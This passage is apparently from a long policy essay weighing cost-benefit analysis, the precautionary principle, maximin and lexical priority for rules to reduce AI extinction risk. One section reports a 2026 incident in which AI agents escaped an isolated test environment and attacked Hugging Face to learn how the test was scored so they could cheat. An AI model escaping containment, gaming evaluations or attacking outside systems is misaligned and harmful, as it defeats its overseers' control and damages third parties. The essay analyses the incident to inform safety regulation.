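A government still has to decide whether to adopt a rule. AI Impacts argues that every policy relies on guesses about the future, and that the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than a decision-maker's unstated ones. A regulator who rejects the delay rule as poor value is acting as if it would lower the risk by less than 1 in 12,000, even if she refuses to name a number. She may also have good reasons to reject it that don't depend on estimating extinction risk, such as a fear that officials would abuse the power.

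Break-even figures make the uncertainty less of a problem, because the regulator needs only a lower bound on how much the rule reduces the risk. If the risk is 10%, the delay rule breaks even by removing about 1/1,200 of it. If only a tenth of that 10% is literal extinction, the rule has to remove 1/120 of the extinction risk. If the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is right, it has to remove 1/45. People who disagree widely about the danger could therefore agree about the rule. But the assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage point is more than a quarter of the superforecasters' estimate of the total risk up to 2100, which is a lot to expect from a temporary delay.

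The lower bound has to apply to the reduction in risk, but survey questions are mostly about the risk itself. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is at least as strong here, since nobody has a reference class or a record of accuracy for the effects of AI safety rules either. It also becomes harder to answer as the required reduction gets smaller. A rule that cost $1 a person would break even if it lowered the risk by 1 in 10 million. It is easy to imagine a rule doing that, but just as easy to imagine it raising the risk by the same amount, for instance by driving one research team to a less careful country. A low break-even point therefore supports a rule only if there is good reason to think the rule does more good than harm.

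Doubt about the estimates doesn't justify treating the risk as zero, though. Suppose a regulator is 90% confident that the risk is only 0.01%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the pessimists are right and it is 10%. Her overall probability is

$$0.9 \times 0.01\% + 0.1 \times 10\% \approx 1\%$$

This is a hundred times the figure she considers most likely. Expected benefits depend on the average, and a few high values can raise it a lot, which is also why the mean in the AI Impacts survey is almost twice the median. The calculation is only as reliable as the 10% weight she gives the pessimists, and she shouldn't give the same weight to every alarming theory.

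Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies, such as better computer security, that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk of extinction were negligible. This is sound advice where such policies exist, but it doesn't settle whether to adopt a costly rule whose main benefit is a lower chance of extinction.

### Fat tails

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman thought that uncertainty about a disaster could itself be a reason to spend heavily. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he proved what he called the dismal theorem, which says that under certain assumptions there is no limit to what people should pay for a little protection.

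The reasoning compares how fast disasters become less likely with how fast they become worse. At γ = 2, each halving of consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable, because people have less. Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption falls to half its present level, a 0.1% chance that it falls to a quarter, and so on, with each further halving a tenth as likely. An extra dollar available in those disasters is then worth, in today's dollars,

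$$0.01\times 4 + 0.001\times 16 + 0.0001\times 64 + \dots \approx 0.07$$

If each further halving is a third as likely instead, the terms grow:

$$0.04 + 0.053 + 0.071 + \dots = \infty$$

The probabilities in the second sum have a fat tail, meaning they shrink too slowly to offset the greater harm as the outcomes get worse. Together, these disasters have only a 1.5% chance of happening, but the worst of them dominate the calculation however unlikely they are.

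Weitzman expects fat tails because people have to learn how variable the world is from a limited record, so they can't rule out that the true range of outcomes is much wider than anything they have seen. In his model, this makes the tail so fat that the sum is infinite for any positive γ, and no finite amount of additional data makes the tail thin enough for the sum to be finite.

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won the Nobel prize for his work on climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail has to be fat enough for the degree of risk aversion, which in the example means that each halving has to be at least a quarter as likely as the one before. The value of an extra dollar also has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, which would make people willing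 to pay almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin. In practice, people accept small risks of death for minor benefits, such as when they cross a busy road to buy a coffee. Nordhaus also emphasized that society can often learn about a danger and change course before the worst happens.

A floor under consumption makes the sum finite. The extra dollar in the second sum would be worth about $0.20 if consumption could never fall below an eighth of today's level, and about $2.30 if the floor were roughly a thousandth of today's level. Weitzman accepted that some bound must exist, but pointed out that nobody knows what it is and that the answer depends heavily on it.

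The theorem doesn't carry over well to extinction, because it relies on adding up losses from ever-worse outcomes, and extinction can't keep getting worse for the people who die. If each person alive loses a remaining life worth $10 million, the expected loss can't exceed $10 million a person, however uncertain the probability is. The expected loss could be unlimited only if humanity's survival had unlimited value, for example if all future people counted equally and their number had no limit. A very long future would make the loss very large but still finite.

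Disasters that leave survivors in permanent misery fit the theorem better. In Jones's formula with γ = 2, wellbeing falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so extreme poverty can be worse than extinction by any margin. But that formula already gives absurd results for people who are poor today, so it only weakly supports unlimited spending. Weitzman's point about bounds is more useful, because estimates of what to spend on survival depend on how much people value it beyond their own lives, and market data provide little evidence of that.

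### Unknown odds

Many people prefer bets with known probabilities to bets with unknown ones, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. Daniel Ellsberg described an example in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever color wins. No single estimate of the second urn's contents can justify this, because someone who thinks it holds fewer than 50 red balls should prefer it when betting on black.

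A standard way to model ambiguity aversion, which Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1989, is to consider a range of probabilities and judge each option by the probability that makes it look worst. Unlike maximin, this still uses probabilities. Suppose the risk from AI is between 0.1% and 10%, and the delay rule is known to remove a fiftieth of that risk. The rule is then worth between $200 and $20,000 a person. An ambiguity-averse regulator judges both options at a risk of 10%, so she adopts the rule.

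The result changes if she doesn't know whether the delay works. In the worst case, she pays $850 and still faces the full 10% risk, so she rejects the delay. Ambiguity aversion therefore favors rules that reliably reduce an uncertain danger and counts against rules whose effect is in doubt. The effect of most proposals to slow AI is at least as uncertain as the danger.

Analysts call it deep uncertainty when experts can't agree on the probabilities or on how the system works. One response, which researchers at RAND developed, is to test each policy in many scenarios and look for one that does tolerably well in most of them. More safety research may be such a policy for AI, since 72% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey support it. They disagree about speed, and researchers can evidently consider the danger high without favoring a slowdown. According to Portfolio, 34% would be most optimistic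 if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34% if it developed more slowly, and 29% if it continued at the current pace.

### What the 2026 incidents add

AI Impacts collected its answers 19 months before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had got out of their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test. SMARTmania reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the attack. The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

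The attack should change an estimate of extinction risk only to the extent that it was more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one. Suppose someone started at 5% and thinks the attack was twice as likely in the world heading for catastrophe. The odds go from 5:95 to 10:95, and the probability rises to about 9.5%. Someone who started at 0.38% would rise to about 0.76%. The factor of two is invented, and it should be smaller for anyone who already expected score-seeking agents to break rules. For someone who had doubted that current systems could escape a test and attack a real company, the attack is strong evidence that they can, but weaker evidence about extinction.

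It can't show that AI systems want to harm people, because these agents were pursuing a score. It also doesn't show that they could resist a determined effort to shut them down or obtain the means to kill everyone. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, similarly argues that the success of AI systems that can modify themselves doesn't by itself demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

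Nuclear regulators assess near misses by estimating the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, causing a meltdown, and combining this with how often such incidents occur. For AI, the frequency is hard to estimate without knowing how many agents ran without escaping, and nobody knows the chance of escalation. At one escape a year, preventing escapes for a year would match the delay rule's break-even point if 1 in 12,000 escapes led to extinction. A regulator can't determine from the incident whether the true figure is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 million.

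Reactions to the incidents are even weaker evidence. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that, of 103 AI researchers polled online by the news site Cybernews in October, 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. These opinions partly reflect the same incidents, so a regulator who raised her estimate once for the attack and again for the reactions to it would be counting some of the evidence twice.

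The attack is more informative about which rules to choose. Delaying release would not have prevented it, but stricter isolation of test environments might have. The case for stricter isolation doesn't require an estimate of the probability of extinction, because the agents had already broken into another company.

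## What would a precautionary rule require?

The precautionary principle applies to harder cases, where the harm hasn't happened yet. Its supporters disagree about whether it permits protective measures or requires them, and about who has to produce the evidence.

### Weak and strong versions

Governments adopted the most influential version of the precautionary principle at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. According to the text in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, if the environment faces serious or irreversible damage, governments may not treat scientific uncertainty as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures". This rules out only one argument for waiting. An official who accepts it could still reject the delay rule because it costs too much or wouldn't work.

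About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin. Under their version, when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and whoever proposes the activity "should bear the burden of proof". They left out Rio's references to serious damage and to cost.

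Critics call the weak version trivial because everyone already takes precautions against unproven dangers, such as by buying smoke alarms. But for decades, officials dismissed warnings about asbestos because nobody had proved the link to lung disease. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) describes a similar argument over a California bill on advanced AI, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, said the bill would make developers write "speculative fiction about imagined threats". Under the Rio text, a lack of full scientific certainty doesn't justify postponing cost-effective precautions. But the group also said the threats had no basis in reality, and the text doesn't specify how much evidence a threat needs.

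Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They combine the precautionary principle, which appears in treaties on the climate, chemicals and biotechnology, with the human right to life. The legal basis is uncertain. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a general principle of law, and some scholars think the principle applies only to the environment.

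### The burden of proof

Reversing the burden of proof means that a developer has to show that its system meets some standard of safety. The standard can't be complete safety, which nobody could prove, and a lot depends on where the government sets it. Suppose that holding back a system would cost $850 a person and remove all of its danger. The break-even danger is then about 1 in 12,000, which would be a natural standard. If the evidence is compatible with any danger between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, neither side can prove its case, and the developer can release the system only if the burden is on the regulator.

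Even a reasonable standard can be hard to meet. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 12,000 uses, a developer would need about 36,000 tests without a failure. It could automate that many tests for ordinary errors, but it couldn't measure the risk of extinction through repeated trials. It could instead provide evidence on narrower questions, such as whether its agents can escape an isolated environment.

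Developers also control most of the evidence. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, points out that a company may avoid studying its product if the law treats it as safe until somebody proves otherwise. She suggests sharing the burden of proof. People who want a restriction would have to present some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and the company would then have to supply certain information to get approval. For AI, a regulator could cite the escapes of 2026 and demand test results that only the developer can produce.

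### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance. If officials must prevent every possible risk to health or safety, however speculative, the principle ends up "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between", because each of these carries risks. With AI, releasing a powerful system might lead to a catastrophe, while withholding it might delay a cure or leave a country slower to detect a new pathogen.

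Sunstein thinks the principle seems usable only because people overlook some risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so deaths from a new technology trouble them more than deaths that a delayed cure would have prevented. They assume nature is benign. They worry about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, and overlook others, such as heat waves. They think about how bad an outcome would be instead of how likely it is, and neglect the side effects of regulation. These biases don't all favor restricting AI, though. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so people may take the danger less seriously than a plane crash, even if films have made it easier to imagine.

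The economist Alan Randall replies that the objection works only if any risk triggers the principle and if the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions require a severe danger. A version that covers only threats to the lives of most of humanity would apply to a sufficiently dangerous AI system but not to a delayed cancer drug. That removes the contradiction, but only by ignoring the patients who die waiting for the drug. Restricting AI could also conceivably lead to a catastrophe.

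### When maximin is reasonable

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is an obvious way to make the precautionary principle precise because it doesn't need probabilities. But it can be absurdly cautious. Suppose one option yields 7 in good circumstances and 6 in bad ones, while another yields 15 in good ones and 5 in bad ones. Maximin selects the first, even if good circumstances have a 99% chance and the second would average about 15 instead of 7. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but considers it attractive under some conditions.

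The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed four conditions in 2006, based on the work of John Rawls. Maximin is reasonable, he argues, if:

- nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities;
- the people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes; and
- those outcomes are realistic possibilities.

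Insurance is his everyday example. A family that insures its house gives up money it can spare in order to avoid ruin.

Probability estimates for extinction are unreliable, as the wide spread of published figures suggests. The philosopher Greg Bognar thinks this doesn't justify a special rule. He would treat the outcomes as equally likely and choose the option with the best average result, which he says leads to the same choices wherever Gardiner's conditions hold. But the result depends on how someone lists the outcomes. Extinction gets 50% if the only alternative is "no extinction", but only 25% if the list is extinction, permanent tyranny, collapse and none of these. Gardiner's caution about the numbers seems more sensible, though it doesn't extend to every danger from AI, because fraud and ordinary cyberattacks are common enough to measure.

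Gains above the minimum plausibly matter little if they are only money and the people receiving them are rich. In Jones's model at γ = 2, even infinite consumption would raise an average American's wellbeing by only a sixth.

The prospect that AI could improve medicine and lengthen lives undermines this part of the case. In the same model, the highest acceptable extinction risk rises from about 5% to 29% if AI also halves the death rate. For someone with a fatal illness, the minimum that a ban on advanced AI guarantees is an early death. Gardiner's condition applies to the people who make the decision, so healthy, well-paid officials might satisfy it even when many of the people they govern do not.

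A temporary delay comes closer to meeting the condition than a ban. Most people would still get the treatments, though those who died during the delay would not. The government could reduce this loss by exempting specialized medical systems, provided they can develop the treatments without relying on the most capable general systems.

Maximin favors doing without advanced AI only if nothing as bad as extinction could happen without it. Shulman and Thornley's figures for engineered pandemics and nuclear war imply about an 8% chance of a global catastrophe over the next century with no contribution from AI. If a pandemic could kill everyone, the worst outcome is the same with or without advanced AI, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to the "astronomical opportunity cost" of never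 building it. On the other hand, AI might make engineered pandemics more likely. A regulator can't settle this without comparing probabilities, which maximin was meant to avoid.

The delay rule has the same problem. The table shows what each person would lose in four situations, with death counted as a loss of $10 million.

| Situation | Release now | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is harmless | $0 | $850 |
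| The AI is fatal unless delayed | $10,000,000 | $850 |
| The AI is fatal either way | $10,000,000 | $10,000,850 |
| The AI is harmless, but a delay lets a careless rival release a fatal one | $0 | $10,000,850 |

In the worst case, people pay for the delay and die anyway. Maximin therefore recommends immediate release, to save $850.

Some writers prefer minimax regret, which compares each option with the best one available in the same situation and picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall. If we ignore the careless rival, releasing the system could turn out $9,999,150 worse than delaying it, while delaying could turn out only $850 worse than releasing, so the rule favors delay. Once the rival is included, delaying could turn out $10,000,850 worse, so the rule favors release, even with no evidence about how likely the rival is.

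**Is extinction realistic?** This condition should exclude far-fetched possibilities from the table. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that scholars of precaution agree that the threat must be realistic. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) argues that the bar for taking a risk seriously should fall as the potential damage grows. The bioethicist David Resnik looks for scientific arguments, such as precedents and a coherent explanation of how the harm would happen, but doesn't require a probability.

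There is some evidence that human extinction from AI is a realistic threat. Agents have escaped from a test and attacked a real company, and researchers can explain why a capable system with harmful aims might resist correction, though no system has shown that it could kill everyone. This evidence is enough to justify investigation and inexpensive protections. But a regulator has to apply the same standard to the dangers of restriction, which could realistically help a careless rival or hold back AI that might have stopped a pandemic. Gardiner's conditions therefore don't support a permanent ban, but they give some support to a short delay if there is good evidence that it would make people safer.

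### Sunstein's and Steel's repairs

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) proposes taking precautions against worst cases when the outcomes could be catastrophic. He gives three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected cost of catastrophic losses. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. Officials also sometimes face uncertainty in the strict sense, where they can't assign probabilities.

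Only strict uncertainty takes Sunstein beyond cost-benefit analysis. A regulator can correct for neglect and political delay by doing the ordinary calculation carefully and acting on it. Under strict uncertainty, his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* treats maximin as appealing when the possible outcomes are extremely bad. Maximin then faces the earlier problem that restrictions can have terrible worst cases too.

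The philosopher Daniel Steel deals with this problem more directly by building a separate rule for each situation. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that no single principle covers everything people regard as precaution, and Steel's approach fits that argument. Each of Steel's rules specifies a type of harm, a standard of evidence and a protection. The regulator chooses a safety target and then the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice.

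Consistency means that the rule can't recommend a protection and also recommend against it. Steel's example is a carbon tax, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Climate change could severely harm many millions of people, while an effective tax would reduce global GDP by an estimated 1 to 3.5% by 2050, which Steel doesn't consider an economic catastrophe. A rule against catastrophes can therefore recommend the tax without also forbidding it. Steel adds a test of efficiency, which selects the cheapest of the protections that pass the consistency test. He calls the two requirements together proportionality.

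Whether Steel's rule is consistent depends on how harm is defined. Under the $100 billion threshold that Saeri and colleagues used, the delay rule would itself count as a catastrophe, so Steel's rule would forbid what it recommends. Counting only extinction as harm avoids this contradiction, unless the delay could also realistically lead to extinction.

A related review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Steel doesn't define "catastrophic" clearly enough to compare deaths with economic losses. It also objects that he counts the same danger more than once by calling for precaution in both the science and the decision. For AI, suppose evaluators deliberately report ten times their best estimate of the risk, and a regulator then requires the reported risk to be at most a tenth of the acceptable level. The developer faces a hundredfold safety margin that nobody chose. Evaluators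 can avoid this by reporting their best estimate and its uncertainty, and leaving the safety margin to the regulator.

### What the delay rule would need

If a regulator knows that the delay would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage point, she doesn't need the precautionary principle, because the rule already passes a cost-benefit test. If she doesn't know this, the principle prevents her from rejecting the delay merely because the danger is unproven, but she still needs some facts about the delay itself.

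A regulator considering the delay rule needs a credible account of how the systems would cause extinction after release, since the rule does not address dangers during development. She also needs reason to think that developers would use the time to make the systems safer. A plan for particular tests would be much better evidence of this than a promise to do more research. To apply the consistency test, she needs to know how close the nearest rival is and how careful it would be. To apply the efficiency test, she needs to know whether a cheaper protection would meet the same safety target.

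The regulator also has to decide which choices to judge together. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, raises this problem in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. Suppose a developer plans 100 releases, each with a 0.01% chance of causing extinction, and precaution applies above 0.1%. No single release reaches the threshold, but the total risk is about 1%. Each release may also bring clear benefits to medicine or public services, so a regulator who considers them one at a time will approve them all, but one who considers the whole series may stop it. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will choose the wider view, given their record on climate change.

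The wider view is right when risk adds up across releases, but it doesn't require a ban on the whole series. A regulator could cap the total risk and count each release's risk against the cap, although she would again need probability estimates. She could also hold back the systems that add the most danger for the least benefit.

Finally, she needs a way to end the delay. World Trade Organization rules on food safety and animal and plant health let governments adopt provisional protections when evidence is insufficient. Randall thinks a good precaution should also produce evidence about the threat. The delay rule could do so if it required developers to test the systems they held back, share the results with the regulator and release any system that met a published standard.

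Until she has these facts, Steel's tests favor stricter isolation and compulsory testing over the delay. These measures cost much less, and it is hard to see how they would cause a catastrophe. If they failed to meet the safety target, the case for the delay would be much stronger, even without proof that a catastrophe was coming.

### The case for permission by default

The philosopher Max More, who favors using technology to enhance human abilities, proposed the proactionary principle as an alternative to precaution. He considers the freedom to innovate highly valuable, perhaps even critical to humanity, and his principle puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a technology. He wants governments to judge risks by the available science instead of public perception, and to count the opportunities lost through a restriction along with its direct costs. The policy analyst Adam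 Thierer argues similarly in *Permissionless Innovation* that people should generally be free to try new technologies, and that governments should deal with problems as they arise unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm.

Critics' best argument against a precautionary rule is that people often learn how to make a technology safe by using it. Doctors discovered some blood groups only by giving transfusions. If a government forbids an activity because too little is known about it, the ban may preserve that uncertainty by preventing anyone from learning more.

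Learning by doing works when mistakes are small enough to correct, so arguments for it, including this one, are weak when a mistake could cause extinction. Thierer's exception for serious harm could cover that risk, but much depends on what counts as a compelling case for harm. If it requires proof, the exception would apply too late to prevent extinction. If credible evidence of a realistic danger is enough, his position is close to the weaker versions of the precautionary principle.

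More's principle is also closer to Steel's than its name suggests, because it allows protections in proportion to the probability and size of the harm. If the delay lowered the risk as much as the example assumes, More's test would seem to favor it. He and Steel are more likely to disagree when nobody knows how much the delay would help, in which case More would allow the release until someone had made the case against it.

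That is a sensible default for most software, since a company can withdraw a faulty product and compensate its customers. Arcuri's shared burden is better for a system that might cause irreversible harm. Critics would have to describe a realistic danger, and the developer, who has the system and the test results, would have to answer them before release.

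## Should survival take absolute priority over economic gains?

A precautionary regulator still considers costs, if only to choose the cheapest adequate protection. Some people think regulators should ignore costs entirely when humanity's survival is at stake. They may mean either of two things, each supported by quite different arguments.

Giving survival strict lexical priority means accepting no increase in extinction risk, however small, for any economic gain. Ordinary expected value reasoning supports a near-absolute priority instead. If humanity could last for a very long time, even a small chance of losing that future is an enormous expected loss, so survival nearly always outweighs money. A large enough economic gain could still justify a small enough increase in risk.

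Suppose that a billion people are alive at any time over the next billion years, and each lives for a century. That makes 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) future lives. If each is worth $10 million, the delay rule, which costs about $289 billion, breaks even when it lowers the chance of extinction by

$$\frac{\$289\text{ billion}}{10^{16}\times\$10\text{ million}} \approx 2.9\times 10^{-12}$$

or about 1 in 350 billion. The figure was 1 in 12,000 when only living Americans counted.

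### The case for strict priority

The best argument for giving survival strict priority is that wealth, health, freedom and every other good are worth something only while there are people to have them. Extinction is also permanent, while a country can make up for a lost decade of growth.

Many people also believe that some losses are too serious for trivial benefits to outweigh. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* discusses the principle that no number of mild headaches could be as bad as the death of one innocent person. A slightly larger television seems about as trivial as a headache compared with the end of humanity.

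However, if survival matters because it makes other goods possible, its value depends on how much those goods are worth. They may be worth a vast amount, but that does not justify refusing every trade-off between survival and other gains. A person's survival is likewise necessary for everything good in their life, yet most of us would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, despite a tiny chance of a fatal accident.

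The headache principle also applies to choices whose results are certain. A choice between certain extinction and certain growth is easy, since higher incomes are worthless if nobody is alive to spend them. Giving survival strict priority makes a practical difference mainly when extinction is only a possibility, and it is harder to defend in those cases.

### Any risk at all

*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) argues that anyone who gives an aim lexical priority has to decide how large a risk must be before the priority applies. It could apply to any risk above zero, only to certain harm, or to risks above some level in between.

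If survival takes absolute priority over economic gains at any level of risk above zero, a one-in-a-billion cut in the chance of extinction justifies any economic loss. Economic gains would hardly ever matter, because almost every policy has some remote effect on that chance. *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (Bostrom, 2014) gives the example of a secretary who sets up a mailing list for Oxford's computer science department. The list saves everyone time, but it might also help AI to arrive slightly sooner, and Bostrom thinks it could make the world worse on balance. Under absolute priority, the remote effect on AI would decide whether the list was justified, however much time it saved. A government would have to judge even bus timetables and tax forms by their remote effects on extinction risk.

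If survival takes priority over economic gains only when a policy is certain to cause extinction, the rule would never apply, because no policy is certain to do so. A regulator could accept a 99% chance of extinction for a large enough economic gain.

Strict priority also violates the continuity axiom, a standard assumption of decision theory. Suppose outcome A is better than B, and B is better than C. According to the axiom, there is some probability p at which B is as good as a gamble with a chance p of A and 1 − p of C. If A is survival with all the benefits of AI, B is survival without them and C is extinction, then some chance of extinction is just small enough to make the gamble acceptable. Jones's risk cutoffs estimate that chance. Strict priority instead rejects the gamble at any chance of extinction above zero.

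Defenders of absolute priority for survival can reject the axiom. Martin Smith doesn't think it is obviously correct, because many people believe that nobody should risk a terrible outcome for a minor benefit, however unlikely that outcome is. But defenders who reject it need another way to compare risks. Treating extinction as an infinite loss doesn't work, because any chance of extinction would then be an infinite expected loss, and a 20% risk would be no worse than a 1% risk.

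A better method is to score each policy separately on survival and on wealth, and to compare wealth only if the survival scores are equal, much as a dictionary uses the second letter only when the first letters match. A 1% risk then scores −0.01 and a 20% risk scores −0.2, so the smaller risk ranks higher. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* uses lexical rankings to express Steel's precautionary principle in terms of decision theory. Separate scores still leave the original problem that a one-in-a-billion difference in survival outweighs any difference in wealth.

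### Setting a limit

A more moderate defender could set a limit. Suppose a regulator may trade risks below 1% against economic gains, but may not accept a risk above 1% for any gain. Two AI projects would each bring large benefits, and each carries an independent 0.6% chance of extinction. The regulator may approve either project, whether or not the other goes ahead. But the chance that at least one of them causes extinction is

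$$1-(0.994)^2 \approx 1.2\%$$

so the regulator may not approve both.

Michael Smith and Frank Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise this problem for moral rules that allow no exceptions. They imagine a skier who is about to kill several people and a bystander who could shoot him but doesn't know whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose the bystander may shoot whenever the chance that the skier is innocent is low enough. With two skiers, it could then be permissible to shoot each one but forbidden to shoot both, because the chance that at least one of them is innocent is higher.

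The obvious reply is to apply the limit to the total risk, for example across Vredenburgh's series of releases. Huemer objects that this becomes absurd when there are many small risks. If each project carried a 0.001% chance of extinction, about 1,000 of them would reach the 1% limit. The regulator would then have to reject the next project over its 0.001% risk, however many lives it would save.

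The regulator would also have to decide whose projects count toward the limit. If foreign projects count, a risky launch abroad could make a hospital's AI system impermissible at home. If each developer has its own 1% limit, 100 developers could each reach it, for a total risk of 63%.

Limiting the risk to each person is no better, because a 1% limit would forbid a project with a 1.1% chance of killing one person but allow one with a 0.9% chance of killing everyone.

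A cap on total risk can still be a sensible administrative rule, but officials would have to choose between projects by comparing their benefits with their risks. They would then trade survival against economic gain, which strict priority was supposed to rule out.

Martin Smith takes a different approach, letting people ignore sufficiently small risks. This permits the drive to the pharmacy, but he points out that it can also permit too much. If people may ignore risks below 1 in 5 million, they may give a friend a pill from a pile of 10 million identical pills, of which one is poisoned and the rest cure headaches. Many would find this much less acceptable than the drive. Smith therefore defines negligible risks by how abnormal the outcome would be instead of how improbable it is. A crash is presumably abnormal because something has to go wrong, whereas picking the poisoned pill is no more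 abnormal than picking any other.

This is ingenious, but it doesn't help much with AI, because people disagree about whether losing control of a very capable system would be abnormal. Ignoring small probabilities is also a strange policy for someone who thinks survival matters more than anything else. A 1 in 5 million chance of extinction means 1,600 expected deaths in a population of 8 billion.

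Huemer would replace lexical priority with a large but finite weight for each aim, which a regulator can multiply by the probability of harm. A government could still value survival very highly. If it valued humanity's survival at ten times the combined value of the lives of people now alive, the break-even reduction for the delay rule would fall from about 1 in 12,000 to about 1 in 118,000. The only advantage I see in refusing to name such a weight is that defenders of lexical priority avoid having to argue about how large it should be.

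### Which policy is safer?

Strict priority favors whichever policy gives humanity the better chance of survival, which isn't necessarily restricting AI. A superintelligent AI might end the dangers of engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which come to about 0.08% a year on Shulman and Thornley's figures. The decision to delay AI could then depend on a difference of 0.02 percentage points between two guesses. If a year's delay lowered the AI risk by 0.09 points, strict priority would require it at any cost. If the delay lowered the risk by only 0.07 points, strict priority would forbid it even if it were free, and the government might have to speed AI up at any cost.

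Even the direction of such effects is hard to tell. In his 2014 talk, Bostrom shows how the case for funding nanotechnology, or molecular-scale engineering, can reverse several times. Nanotechnology could produce terrible weapons, which is a reason not to fund it. But if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people may develop it first. If the responsible people are already ahead, though, more money only shortens the time to prepare. However, serious preparation may not begin until a large project is under way, which is a reason to start one early.

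He thought AI should probably arrive a little more slowly than it otherwise would, but that someone who expected another technology to cause extinction soon might want AI as early as possible. He also found it very difficult to tell whether faster economic growth would help or harm survival. With so much doubt, officials who give survival strict priority base their decision entirely on the least reliable estimate and ignore costs they can measure much better.

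A defender of absolute priority could treat policies with nearly equal risks as tied and choose between them based on economic gains. But small differences in risk add up, as they do in Vredenburgh's series of releases, so a long run of profitable steps could raise the risk of extinction substantially without survival ever affecting a decision.

### A very long future

Near-absolute priority avoids these paradoxes because it allows some risk to survival in exchange for economic gains, but only if the gains are extremely large. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling the region would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives.

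This looks like an argument for the fastest possible technological progress, but Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because any realistic delay is tiny compared with the lifespan of galaxies. If the future would last a billion years, an extra percentage point of probability that it happens is worth

$$0.01\times 1\text{ billion years} = 10\text{ million years}$$

of delay. For utilitarians who want the greatest total wellbeing, he therefore makes reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". By 2013 he had turned this into a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

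The argument for putting survival first is a version of the efficiency standard that places a very large value on survival. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) list both avoiding destruction by AI and taking advantage of its opportunities under "efficiency", because both protect or increase what there is to share.

The moral argument for prioritizing survival also doesn't require utilitarianism. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of today's most important decisions is their effect on the long-term future, and people can reach it from various moral theories. Bostrom's argument assumes only that a significant part of what is good adds up across people and that later goods aren't heavily discounted. Shulman and Thornley's objection that no democracy would accept the resulting sacrifices is about what governments can do, so it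 doesn't refute the moral argument.

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the size of the stakes in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). A very long future is likely only if the risk of extinction becomes very low and stays low. Suppose instead that the risk is r in every century, and that each century humanity survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then

$$\frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

and lowering this century's risk by x adds xv/r. If r is 10%, a percentage point is worth a tenth of a century, or 10 years of civilization instead of 10 million. Removing this century's risk entirely adds exactly one century's worth of value, whatever r is. To get Bostrom's 10 million years, later risk would have to average about 1 in 10 million per century.

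Pessimism about existential risk can weaken the case for giving survival overwhelming priority, because if every century is very dangerous, surviving this one mostly exposes humanity to the dangers of the next. Thorstad also objects that estimates of huge future populations assume people will fill the available space, although birth rates tend to fall as countries get richer.

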